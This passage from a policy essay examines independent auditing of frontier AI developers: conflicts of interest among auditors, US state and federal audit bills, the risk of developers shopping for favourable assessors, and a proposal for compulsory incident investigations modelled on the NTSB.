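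The proposals also come partly from people who would benefit from them. *Frontier AI Auditing* has many authors, including staff of METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and UL Solutions, which could all expect more work if audits became compulsory. Kalkar and all three co-authors belong to an Independent AI Evaluation Foundation. Four of the eight people who wrote the paper on embedded assessment also contributed to the one on auditing, so the two papers are not fully independent support for deeper access. None of this makes the proposals wrong, and the people who have tried to assess a developer know best what stopped them.

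### What the state laws require

Several American states have begun to write outside assessment into law, and there are proposals in Congress. The table relies on Kalkar and colleagues' summary.

| Measure | Must a developer be assessed? | Who picks or approves the assessors? | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Yes, once a year, if it is a large frontier developer | The developer hires a qualified third party | Law since July 2026; audits start in 2028 |
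| California SB 813 | No | A state agency designates organisations for their expertise, independence and documented methods | Passed in September 2026; designation by 2028 |
| California AB 1405 | No; the duty falls on auditors | Auditors register with the state | Companion to SB 813; registration by 2029 |
| Connecticut HB 5222 | Pilot programme | The state can select up to five organisations | Passed in May 2026 |
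| FRONTIER AI Act (federal) | Yes, every six months, if it is a large frontier developer | Organisations licensed through the Department of Commerce | Introduced in July 2026 |

Illinois law requires developers to be audited but lets them hire their own auditors. Under a California law, the state will approve assessors, but no one is required to use them. Combining the two would produce mandatory audits by approved auditors, which is close to what the federal bill proposes. In Europe, the Code of Practice already expects its signatories to get outside evaluations, with exceptions.

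The Illinois audit may also be narrower than an audit of catastrophic risk assessments, which is how Kalkar and colleagues describe it. The passage that Charnock and colleagues quote from the act requires an audit of "compliance with the requirements of this Section", and one of those requirements is that the developer publish a framework describing its approach to risk. An auditor could therefore find that a company had complied with the section without judging whether its models were safe. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology, an advocacy group, made a similar complaint about state laws in general, telling Mother Jones that they largely require companies to write their own safety plan and then follow it.

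California's designation could help with credibility by proxy. A legislator who has never heard of METR would at least know that a public body had checked its expertise and independence. This would help only if the agency could recognise good methods, and Kalkar and colleagues point out that, according to many of the bills, no settled standards exist for assessing AI systems or their assessors.

Surveys suggest that Americans support independent AI safety standards and verification. Kalkar and colleagues cite a Quinnipiac University poll in which 86 percent favoured compulsory independent safety standards, even if this slowed AI development. They also cite a survey by Fathom in which 67 percent had a positive impression of independent verification organisations. Fathom has an interest in the subject, as it is also one of the two sources they use to define these organisations.

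### Ties to industry

Barring anyone with ties to the industry would probably leave too few people who could do the work, though it is the simplest rule for independence. Much of what an assessor needs to know about a frontier model is hard to learn without having worked at a developer or alongside one. Brundage and colleagues already consider the shortage of auditors one of the most urgent problems. They propose waiting periods for people who move between industry and auditing in either direction, and joint teams where no single organisation knows enough. An official would have good reason to prefer a former OpenAI engineer to an outsider who has no industry ties but can't interpret a model's transcripts.

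The usual alternative is disclosure, but METR's example shows how little it can achieve. METR explains in a footnote that its work depends on good relationships with companies. It admits that concern that a report might discourage developers from inviting investigators in future influenced judgement calls during drafting, editing and redaction, though it stands by its substantive conclusions. This is unusually frank, and readers are better off knowing it, but they can't correct for the influence because they don't know which judgements it affected or by how much.

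Disclosure also fails to reveal bias that comes from the choice of assessor. Suppose five honest assessors, none with any ties to a developer, each have a 30 percent chance of wrongly approving a weak set of safeguards. If the developer could consult them one after another and publish only a favourable report, it would get one with probability

1 − 0.7^5 = 0.83

or 83 percent. The published report would carry a truthful statement that its authors had no conflicts of interest. Brundage and colleagues want standard terms of engagement partly to stop this kind of shopping around. A duty to announce each assessment before it starts and publish every result would also help. The Illinois law, under which developers hire their own auditors, looks exposed to the problem unless regulators add some such rule.

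Past employment may therefore matter less than who controls the assessor's next job. A former employee can risk annoying the company if a public body selects and pays them and the law entitles them to enter, whereas an academic with no industry money can't if they hope to be invited back. Charnock and colleagues compare embedded assessors with the inspectors who visit nuclear plants, banks and meat processors. Evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI would also work on site, but they don't yet have the inspectors' legal right to be there and would need the companies' permission.

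A legal right of entry can also discourage voluntary cooperation. METR and Redwood benefited from researchers who gave up time during a busy period and from a company willing to supply more data than it first offered. Casar's group, which had only asked for OpenAI's logs by letter, got some of them a week after its deadline. Staff who face an inspector they did not choose may answer only what he asks, and he won't ask about a second message board if he doesn't know it exists.

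Voluntary and compulsory access could cover different situations. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* suggested that the law should compel AI companies to accept an outside investigation after any incident above a preset severity. The commenter's model was the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates American plane crashes. Developers could still invite assessors for routine work, where cooperation helps most. After something like the Hugging Face attack, investigators would choose their own dates and questions, and could ask what the company knew in June.
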